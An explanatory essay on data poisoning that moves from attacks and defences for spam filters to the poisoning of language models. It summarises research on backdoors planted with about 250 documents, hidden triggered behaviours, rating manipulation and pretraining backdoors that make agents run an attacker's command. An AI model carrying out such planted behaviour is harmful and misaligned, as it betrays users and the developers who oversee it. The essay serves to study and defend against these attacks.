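They trained SpamBayes on half of the training sample and scored the other half. For a threshold t, let a be the number of spam messages scoring below t and b the number of ham messages scoring above it. The share a/(a + b) rises with t. They set the lower threshold where this share was 5% and the upper one where it was 95%, and also tried 10% and 90%.

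The filter no longer put any ham in the spam folder, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham "unsure". But it marked almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the sample. A user would get their legitimate mail but have to sort most of the spam by hand, so a spammer who wanted to make the filter useless would have largely succeeded. Moving thresholds can't undo a focused attack either, because that attack changes the order of the scores by raising one ham message's score above those of much of the spam.

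### Testing on mail that nobody could plant

The company's usual test messages come from the same stream as its training mail, so an attacker can plant messages in both. A trusted test set avoids this problem. Bursztein recommends building one from known attacks and normal content, and releasing a new filter only if it classifies that set accurately.

The set should be large enough to show broad damage and varied enough to show narrow damage. The company could include 600 randomly chosen ham messages, plus five recent messages from each of its 100 most important correspondents. The tester has to check the results sender by sender, because blocking all five messages from one supplier would raise the error rate on these 1,100 messages by only 0.45 percentage points. Checking all the labels takes about four and a half hours at 15 seconds a message.

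Some screening methods also need verified clean examples to compare the other data with. According to *SAGE*, they assume anything from 100 examples to 20% of the training data. On a standard image collection, the accuracy of the method that assumes 20% fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the share of verified examples shrank toward 0.5%. For a sample of 10,000 messages, 20% would mean checking 2,000 by hand.

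Securelist raises the question of how long a trusted set stays current as mail changes. Replacing a tenth of the set each month would keep it fairly current, but every replacement gives an attacker a chance to get a message into it. The company can reduce that risk by adding new ham only from correspondents who confirm that they sent it.

### Comparing the new filter with the old one

A new version of the filter can be compared with the previous one on current mail, so the comparison doesn't depend on an ageing test set. Kaspersky's researchers tried several ways of comparing versions after attacking their own filter. Precision and recall had missed the attacks. Standard statistical tests on large samples showed significant differences even between two versions trained on clean data. On small samples they often showed none, because the targeted company's messages might not be in the sample.

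The researchers then used the Wasserstein distance to compare the scores that the old and new versions gave to legitimate mail. For two equally large sets of scores, this distance is the average gap between paired scores when each set is sorted and the lowest is paired with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. To learn how much the distance normally varies, they measured it between versions trained on clean data from different periods. They treated a new version as suspicious if its distance from the old one was larger than normal variation could explain.

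This test raised no alarm for clean versions and detected the poisoned ones, except in the delayed attack. It missed that attack because no current message contained the planted future date.

An attack on a small target could also escape the test. Suppose 20 of 10,000 legitimate messages come from the company under attack, and their scores rise from 0.05 to 0.95 while the others stay the same. The distance is 20 × 0.9/10,000, or 0.0018, which will not stand out if ordinary retraining produces distances of 0.005. The distance also does not depend on which message has which score, so it would be zero if two suppliers' messages exchanged scores.

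Comparing the versions message by message avoids both problems. The company can run both filters on the same week's mail, list the messages whose verdict changed, and group them by sender. Twenty changes that all affect one supplier need an explanation, whereas twenty spread over twenty senders are probably normal.

Comparing a new filter only with last week's can miss a slow attack, because each week's change is small. If the company also compares it with versions from three months and a year ago, small changes in the same direction will add up to a visible one. Some of that change will have legitimate causes, so someone has to read the affected messages.

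### Simulating an attack before release

Those checks look for damage that has already happened. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes how to test a filter against attacks before they happen. The tester first writes down the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and which data the attacker can change. The tester then uses this description to specify how the training and test distributions would differ from those of normal mail.

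Let y be a message's class, and let A be 1 if the attacker made or altered the message and 0 if not. For the training data and the test data separately, the tester specifies three things:

P(x, y, A) = P(y) · P(A | y) · P(x | y, A).

To build a data set, a program needs the share of spam, the share of each class that the attacker controls, and the kind of message the attacker sends. It draws a class, then draws whether the attacker controls the message (A = 1) or not (A = 0), and then picks a message from the matching pile. When A is 0, the pile contains ordinary mail. The table applies this to a sample of 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages.

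| Simulated attack | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Good words added to spam | Unchanged | The attacker controls all the spam and changes up to n words in each message |
| Dictionary attack with 100 messages | Spam rises to 50.5%, and the attacker controls 2% of it | Unchanged |
| Focused attack with 100 messages | The same shares, but the planted messages contain a supplier's vocabulary | Ham from that supplier |
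| Delayed attack | Planted spam imitates the supplier and carries a future date | The supplier's ham, with its dates moved forward |

The last row covers an attack that Kaspersky's other tests missed. A tester can change the dates on old messages and see whether the verdicts change. This works only if the tester guesses the marker correctly, and it could be something other than a date, such as an unusual word or an invisible character.

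Biggio and colleagues used the method to choose a spam filter. They trained eight linear filters on 10,000 messages from the 2007 TREC corpus and tested them on the next 10,000. The filters combined two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. Without an attack, all eight performed about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test was no basis for choosing among them. The researchers then tested the filters against an attacker who had complete knowledge of each one and could add or disguise a growing number of words in every spam message. Changing 30 to 50 words defeated every filter, but their performance fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best throughout.

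Their poisoning example used a network intrusion detector. One setting of the detector performed slightly better on clean data, but worse once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. With the other setting, performance barely changed until that share passed 30%. A designer who looked only at clean data would have picked the first setting.

### Releasing to a few people and keeping a way back

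A trial on a small group catches broad damage quickly. If a filter misclassifies 36% of ham, as in the dictionary attack, ten people who each get 20 legitimate messages a day will have about 72 of their 200 messages misfiled on the first day. But a randomly chosen group will probably miss a focused attack. If one buyer out of 500 employees is expecting the bid, a random group of ten has a 2% chance of including that buyer. The company would do better to choose people who receive a lot of outside mail and ask them to check their spam folders during the trial.

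Bursztein advises operators to prepare for attacks that get through. They need a way to delay or stop the filter while they investigate, and a list of whom to call. They also need an earlier version of the filter to restore. If the filter is retrained weekly and an attacker began planting mail six weeks ago, the last five or six versions may all be damaged.

The company should therefore keep the training messages, with their sources and arrival dates. SpamBayes stores only counts, so once someone identifies the planted messages, a program can subtract their tokens and leave the rest of the filter intact. A neural network generally needs retraining without the planted messages.

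### The retraining dilemma

The company has to decide how much old mail to keep in the training sample. Suppose it retrains every week on equal amounts of spam and ham, and a supplier's name occurs in ten ham messages a week and no spam. The table shows how many messages an attacker would have to plant in a single week to make the name neutral, and how long a real spam campaign that uses the name in 50 messages a week would take to do the same.

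| Mail in the training sample | Planted messages needed in one week | Retrainings before the real campaign has the same effect | How long planted mail stays in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last week | 10 | 1 | 1 week |
| The last 10 weeks | 100 | 2 | 10 weeks |
| The last 52 weeks | 520 | 11 | 52 weeks |

Training a filter on mail from a longer period makes a sudden attack harder, but it also slows the filter's response to real spam, because a filter that counts words can't distinguish planted spam from a new campaign. Planted mail also stays in the training data for longer. A longer period does little to stop a gradual attack, since an attacker who plants ten messages a week for a year ends up with 520 in the sample.

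Keeping a year of ham but only a week of spam doesn't help, because SpamBayes compares the share of ham that contains a word with the share of spam that does. If a name occurs in 0.2% of ham, ten planted messages containing it among 5,000 spam are enough to match that rate, however much ham the company keeps. Using ham and spam from different periods would also bring back the flaw that led filters to treat 2001 as a sign of ham.

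Huang and colleagues consider safe retraining an open problem. They add that the filter's mistakes affect which messages people relabel. An attack message that reaches the inbox may enter the training data when its reader reports it as spam, while ham in the spam folder tends to keep its wrong label.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, suggest measuring an attack by how long ago it started and how long it lasted, instead of by the number of planted examples. An attacker may be able to send a million messages today but can't add any to the mail that arrived last month. In the defence they propose, the operator trains a separate model on each recent period and combines their predictions by vote.

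Suppose the company keeps nine filters, each trained on a different week, and classifies each message by majority vote. If all nine would have classified a message as ham, an attacker who started four weeks ago can change at most four votes, however many messages they plant. The drawback is that a new kind of spam gets through until five of the nine filters recognise it.

This defence also limits Kaspersky's delayed attack. After nine weeks, none of the nine filters has trained on the mail planted today, so a marker meant for use next year will do nothing unless the attacker keeps planting mail. The dates of the training mail have to come from the company's own server, not the message. Wang and Feizi built their benchmark from news headlines, so its results may not carry over to mail.

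### Detectors that decide when to retrain

Another approach is to retrain only when the mail has changed. A drift detector compares new data with the training data and picks out the examples that differ most, often for a person to label. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how data planted by an attacker can cause a false alarm, or make a model adapt too little or too much to a real change. A spammer could plant a batch of messages, then cause a false alarm so that the filter retrains right away.

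*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tested attacks on drift detectors and classifiers together, using Windows and Android software instead of mail. A person inspected the 500 programs that the detector ranked as most unusual, so a malicious program could escape detection only if the classifier labeled it harmless and the detector ranked it outside those 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data.

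In one poisoning experiment, fooling the classifier alone was easy. The attacker added a marker to 100 harmless programs, which entered the training data with correct labels. After retraining, the classifier accepted every malicious program that carried the marker.

Fooling both the classifier and the detector was sometimes harder, and more effort could make an attack less successful. One detector, CADE, uses a network trained to compress each program into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the program from them. Large changes helped malicious programs get past the classifier but made them look unlike anything in the training data, so CADE detected them. Planting more examples with the attacker's marker could also backfire, because the network had to spread them out to reconstruct them all, which moved programs with the marker away from the normal harmless ones.

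That protection depended on the detector's design. Attacks succeeded much more often against another detector, Transcendent, when it relied on a network similar to the classifier. This suggests that a drift detector is more useful to a mail operator if it works differently from the filter. Large attacks do not necessarily defeat themselves, because the attacker could find the best size by testing on a private copy.

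The study's retraining procedure added only the most unusual programs to the training data, and for simplicity the researchers assumed that all of these came from the attacker. In practice, some would come from honest sources. But choosing unusual examples for retraining still lets an attacker add to the training data, since anyone can send something unusual.

### Guarantees that assume a limit on planted mail

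Robust statistical methods give results that a small share of bad data can't change much. Suppose a word occurs in 0.2% of spam in each of eight weeks and in 20% in a ninth, when an attacker planted it. The average of the weekly rates is 2.4%, but the median is still 0.2%. The attacker would have to affect at least five of the nine weeks to change the median much. Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to their network detector by replacing its measure of variation with one based on medians, which greatly reduced the effect of planted traffic.

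Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage any attack within a given limit could do. They studied defenders who remove outliers and then train a linear model on what remains. Let ℓ be the loss, a number that is larger the worse a model θ fits an example. If the attacker adds planted data equal to a share ε of the clean data, the worst loss on new data is at most about

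min over θ of [average ℓ on clean data + ε · (largest ℓ of any example that passes the outlier screen)].

The bound is low if some model fits the clean data well and also does fairly well on the worst example an attacker could get past the screen. The bound assumes that the clean sample is large enough to represent new data and that removing outliers does little harm to that sample.

On two image collections, an ideal screen that knew the true average of each class kept the error at 4% or less in every attack tested, even with 30% planted data. Film reviews and Enron spam were much harder to protect than the images. Planting 3% raised the error on film reviews from 12% to 23%. Text has thousands of irrelevant words, which give an attacker many ways to build a harmful example that passes the screen. The calculated bound for Enron was also well above the damage done by the best attack tested,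 so it gives little information about the true worst case.

A realistic outlier screen has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain planted examples. With 30% planted data, an attacker shifted those averages and raised the error on one image collection from 1% to 40%, which is a good reason to fit the screen on a trusted set. Steinhardt and colleagues intend their bounds for comparing designs, because calculating them requires clean data that the operator of a live system wouldn't have.

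A bound on average error also says nothing about a single bid. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee for each message. Their method uses a fixed rule, based only on a message's own contents, to sort the training sample into k separate parts. It trains one filter on each part and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing a training message changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. With an odd number of filters, if v vote for the verdict and u vote against it, the verdict survives any

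(v − u − 1)/2

additions or removals. A vote of 45 to 6 is safe against 19.

The company would need at least 203 filters, all giving the same verdict, to guarantee that the 101 messages of the dictionary attack could not change it. Each filter would be trained on only about 49 messages, and filters trained on so little mail make more mistakes and differ more often in their verdicts. If a supplier's name occurs in ten ham messages, at most ten of the 203 filters would be trained on a message containing it. An attacker who plants ten messages could change at most ten votes, but the name would hardly help the supplier's real mail either.

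Levine and Feizi's results vary just as much with the difficulty of the task. On a collection of handwritten digits, the guarantee covered more than 500 planted images for at least half the test images, but on a harder collection it covered only nine for the same share.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that much better guarantees may be impossible. It conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a message correctly, no method trained on N examples can withstand more than roughly N/n planted ones. With 10,000 training messages and n = 50, the limit is about 200. Voting among partitions comes within a constant factor of this limit.

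According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers attacks with a planted marker, as long as the marker has no effect without the planted data, so in principle it would cover Kaspersky's delayed attack. But in Kaspersky's experiment with the release date as the marker, the planted messages made up 0.1% of the sample. In a sample of 100 million, that would be 100,000 messages, so a guarantee would require at least 200,001 filters that all agree, each trained on about 500 messages.

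With few partitions, the guarantee is too small to matter, since five filters can guarantee a verdict against at most two planted examples. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that succeeded 92% of the time on average against undefended detectors trained on one set of labels. Most of the success rates stayed close to that of undefended detectors when several defences were tried, including a vote among five partitions.

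*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote, whereas earlier work assumed that one was enough. On a standard image collection, ten partitions withstood up to 26.5% more false labels, at the median, than 1,000 partitions did under the older calculation. The result applies mainly to idealised, infinitely wide neural networks, and it assumes that the attacker can change the labels of training examples but not their contents. The method could eventually help against false "not spam" votes, but it doesn't cover correctly labelled spam stuffed with a supplier's vocabulary.

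### Signals that senders control less

All these guarantees fail if the attacker plants more than the assumed amount, and on an open mail server the attacker decides how much to send. Authentication doesn't depend on that amount, because a mail server can check a message's cryptographic signature against a key that the sender's domain publishes, and sending more forged messages doesn't make a valid signature easier to produce.

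When the company selects training mail, it can leave out any message that claims to come from a supplier's domain but fails authentication. That would stop an attacker who forges the supplier's headers, as in Kaspersky's experiments, provided the supplier signs all its mail. It wouldn't stop spam that mentions the supplier's products but comes from the attacker's own domain.

For that case, the company can limit how much the word counts affect delivery. It could deliver any authenticated message from a domain with which its staff have exchanged mail for at least six months, unless a link or attachment looks dangerous. A focused attack could still ruin the supplier's token scores, but the bid would arrive. However, someone who takes over the supplier's account can also get past the word filter.

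Reputation is weaker protection, because it often depends on the same votes and verdicts that attackers try to influence. It can also undermine the partition guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning (2026)* extends that guarantee to linked data, provided changing one item affects only one partition. If every filter uses a reputation score computed from all the mail, a single false vote can affect them all. A record of whom the staff have written to is harder to influence from outside, since an attacker has to persuade an employee to reply.

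Some suppliers don't sign their mail, and a new bidder has no history with the company. For these bidders, the company can publish a phone number with the deadline and ask them to call if they get no confirmation within a day. The company would then find out about a missing bid whether an attacker, a false label or an ordinary mistake had sent it to the spam folder.

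## Applying the same audit to the training data of language models

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains further on requests paired with good answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

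The audit procedure for the company's spam filter works here too, with a row for each source of data.

| Source | What the developer assumes | Who can write to it | What the developer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Harmful pages are too rare to matter, or filtering removes them | Anyone who publishes a page, edits a shared one or comments on someone else's | Perhaps nothing, since ordinary test scores can stay the same |
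| Bought or crowdsourced examples | The answers are good, and each example is harmless if it looks harmless | Contractors, volunteers who submit conversations, and users of a chatbot whose operator keeps their conversations | Examples that look normal |
| Human ratings | A rating records a stable opinion, and averaging removes errors | Paid raters, users who vote on answers, and whoever decides which rater sees which answer | Disagreement, which also has innocent causes |

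### A nearly constant number of planted documents

Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the training text that the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share of it has to plant more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (the adjustable numbers in a model), and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the text. The planted documents created a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs on half and double the usual amount of text.

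At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if they had to make up the same share of the training data as in the smallest model.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 planted documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
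| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted examples that taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

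The number of planted examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when the planted examples made up 49% of the data. Runs commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

These results undermine any defence that relies on clean data to dilute the planted data. A developer who doubles the web text halves the attacker's share of it, but the attacker still needs only about 250 documents and has twice as many pages to place them on.

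Dilution does limit a different harm, which is that corrupt training text makes a model worse at predicting clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this loss of quality at roughly C·ε^a, where ε is the share of the training text that is corrupt, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. At a share of 0.00016%, the loss would probably be too small to notice. A certified bound on average error could therefore hold even for a model with a working backdoor, because the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in the test data.

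SpamBayes suggests why clean text may not help, though it is only an analogy for neural networks. The number of planted messages needed to neutralise a supplier's name in the filter depends on how many honest messages contain that name, not on the size of the sample. A trigger phrase that honest writers never use is an extreme case, because no amount of honest text can offset the planted documents that contain it.

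### From a web comment to the training sample

An attacker's text has to get into the training sample to have any effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would get in. The researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in stored pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, without posting anything on live sites.

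| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page takes comments | 3.4% of 181,857 pages |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three stages | about 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the training sample. Most of those attempts would fail because the page takes no comments. If the attacker chose only pages with comments, about 4% of the attempts would survive, and the attacker would need roughly 6,300 comments.

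That estimate may be too low. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while these comments averaged 37.5 words, about a thirtieth of the length. If the amount of planted text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would be too few. Moderators may also delete comments, and stored pages can't show how often that happens. Other developers' filters may be stricter than the one open pipeline in the study.

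The kind of text an attacker plants also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65% of documents, but gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1%. A developer who rewrites all its web text would therefore remove most attacks like the one with 250 documents. Planting text through advertisements did not work, because the advertiser's text never appeared in the text the crawlers extracted.

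### Examples that look harmless one at a time

Developers get fine-tuning examples by buying them, asking volunteers for them or keeping conversations from a public chatbot. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a contributor who wants to steal other people's contributions. With 50 planted examples in a set of about 5,000, they could extract 8.8% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.4%. The best filter they tried had an F1 score of only 0.378 at finding the planted examples. This row of the table therefore needs to include the leak of training examples, a kind of harm that the spam filter's table didn't have.

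Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that some poisoning survives defences that filter or rewrite the training data.

Checking examples separately can also miss effects that depend on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model that trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never to prompts that didn't.

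They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to show the trait is

a·(number task) + b·(Michael),

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The planted examples contain both features, so they fix only the sum, a + b = 1. In the researchers' account, training then tends to give the credit to the task, which leaves b small, and a question from Michael about something else gets an English answer. The ordinary lists contain the task without the trait, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1. Michael's name alone then triggers German.

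This is a problem for any screen that tests a suspicious batch by itself. A test like RONI, which rejected the dictionary-attack spam, would have passed the 5,000 lists. A better test would train on the suspicious examples together with clean examples of the same kind, but the tester would still have to guess the trigger.

The result also casts doubt on the rule that the number of planted examples matters and their share of the training set doesn't. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the German answers peaked when 30% were planted and disappeared when all of them were. In the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered there. A developer who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can't safely rely on either a low share or a low count.

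### Ratings treated as ground truth

A rating can be wrong in ways that a spam label can't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often rate answers without having any opinion about them. In one public dataset, a rater saw the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, on three occasions and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another, raters judged how harmful requests were, and 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

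Dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters were more lenient, so averaging wouldn't simply cancel out their errors. But a person who scores nearly everything 100 will also look consistent, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better model. They also accept that ratings work reasonably well when one answer is clearly better than another.

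Even careful raters may disagree for good reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreements about mental-health answers to different professional and moral frameworks. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that combining such ratings into one target can hide answers that many people would accept. Disagreement between volunteers gave an estimate of the error rate in spam labels because each message had a correct label, but an error rate can't be calculated this way when two experts disagree on principle.

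Honest ratings can also be unrepresentative. Suppose Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. Whoever assigns the work can give Alice the health answers and Bob the political ones, and the model will learn that both kinds are unsafe. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested this with 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos. They kept the number of ratings per person and per video fixed, and used people's past ratings to choose who rated what. When they chose raters to push the scores up, the trained model's scores rose by 3.6 points out of 100, and the share of videos it called highly hazardous rose by 12 percentage points. When they chose raters to push the scores down, the scores fell by 3.5 points and the share fell by 9 percentage points.

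This resembles a clean-label attack on a spam filter because every label is correct but the sample is still misleading. The attacker is probably an insider or a contractor who schedules the raters. Liu and colleagues reduced the effect on the road videos by making some assignments with a rule that ignored past ratings.

Outsiders can also add data to this source. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who can only send prompts and vote on the answers, and found that such votes could teach a model false claims and insecure coding habits. The models had 7 billion parameters, and planted votes made up 10% of 2,000 examples. A large provider collects far more honest votes, so the attack would work there only if the number of planted votes matters more than their share. Developers also get bad votes without any attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025)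 includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for an answer that broke the model's safety rules.

### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

A spam filter's training data should represent the mail the filter will receive, but it is unclear what a language model's web text should represent. An auditor could train a classifier to tell web pages from users' requests, and it would probably be right almost every time. Being able to tell a spam filter's training mail from its incoming mail that easily would be a serious warning, but here the result would mean very little because nobody expects web pages to look like requests.

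The developer might want the training text to reflect the web as it is, the languages people speak, or only good writing, and a representative sample would be different for each. An auditor can check a target such as "at least 1% of the text is in Swahili", but the target comes from the developer's aims, not from live data. Fine-tuning examples are an intermediate case, because the auditor can compare their requests with those that users send.

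The second difference is that preference ratings often have no single right answer. A reviewer who doubts a spam label can open the message and ask the recipient whether they signed up for it, and only messages such as newsletters that some people want and others don't remain hard to label. An auditor of preference ratings has to check other things, such as whether a person gives the same answer twice and whose ratings shape the data on each topic.

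The imaginary company replaces its spam filter every week, but developers rarely repeat the pretraining of a large model. A program can subtract a planted message from SpamBayes's counts, while Graf and colleagues note that removing planted text from a large model may mean training it again from scratch. Further training on clean text may help. It slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, though the speed varied with how they had planted it.

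Rare retraining also has an advantage, because an attacker can't shift the model a little each week and the developer has time to inspect the text. But providers periodically update their models with new ratings, so the spam filter's weekly cycle is still a useful comparison for that part of the training.

### Practical danger or laboratory result

The best evidence of practical danger comes from a test of a complete training process. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted text in the pretraining data of three models, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The agents learned from the planted text to run an attacker's command when a request contained a certain kind of ordinary text.

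The backdoor survived the clean training and was stronger in larger models. Given 32 tries at each request, the smallest agent (0.6 billion parameters) ran the command at least once on 13% of requests, and the largest (4 billion) did so on 93%. The poisoned agents did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen nothing wrong. If the trend continues, current commercial models could be more vulnerable because they are much larger.

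That attack used far more planted text than the 250-document one: about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training data. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to post nearly 13 million comments to plant that many. Hu and colleagues also tried a smaller attack with a rarer trigger, using 2,500 documents that contained about as many tokens as the 250 in the earlier study. The largest agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 tries at each. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a harmful action is harder to plant than gibberish.

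Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages of training. In the study of web comments, planted brand preferences mostly faded after fine-tuning, and faded more in larger models, which is the opposite of the trend that Hu and colleagues found. With 0.1% planted text, the largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but only 2.6 points more often after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed response to a trigger rather than a general preference, so neither trend is a safe guide to other behaviours.

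*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't prove that an attacker could teach a frontier model a complex plan for stealing data. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The company argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training sample, since someone who can place one page can make it longer. The attacker also has to choose the text first, and the developer can then examine the data and the finished model.

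The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a small share of poisoned training data is harmless, but too weak to estimate how likely an attack on a commercial model is to succeed. Developers can limit the damage without that estimate. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and giving the agent access only to what it needs. Both measures work the same way however the agent learned a harmful command.
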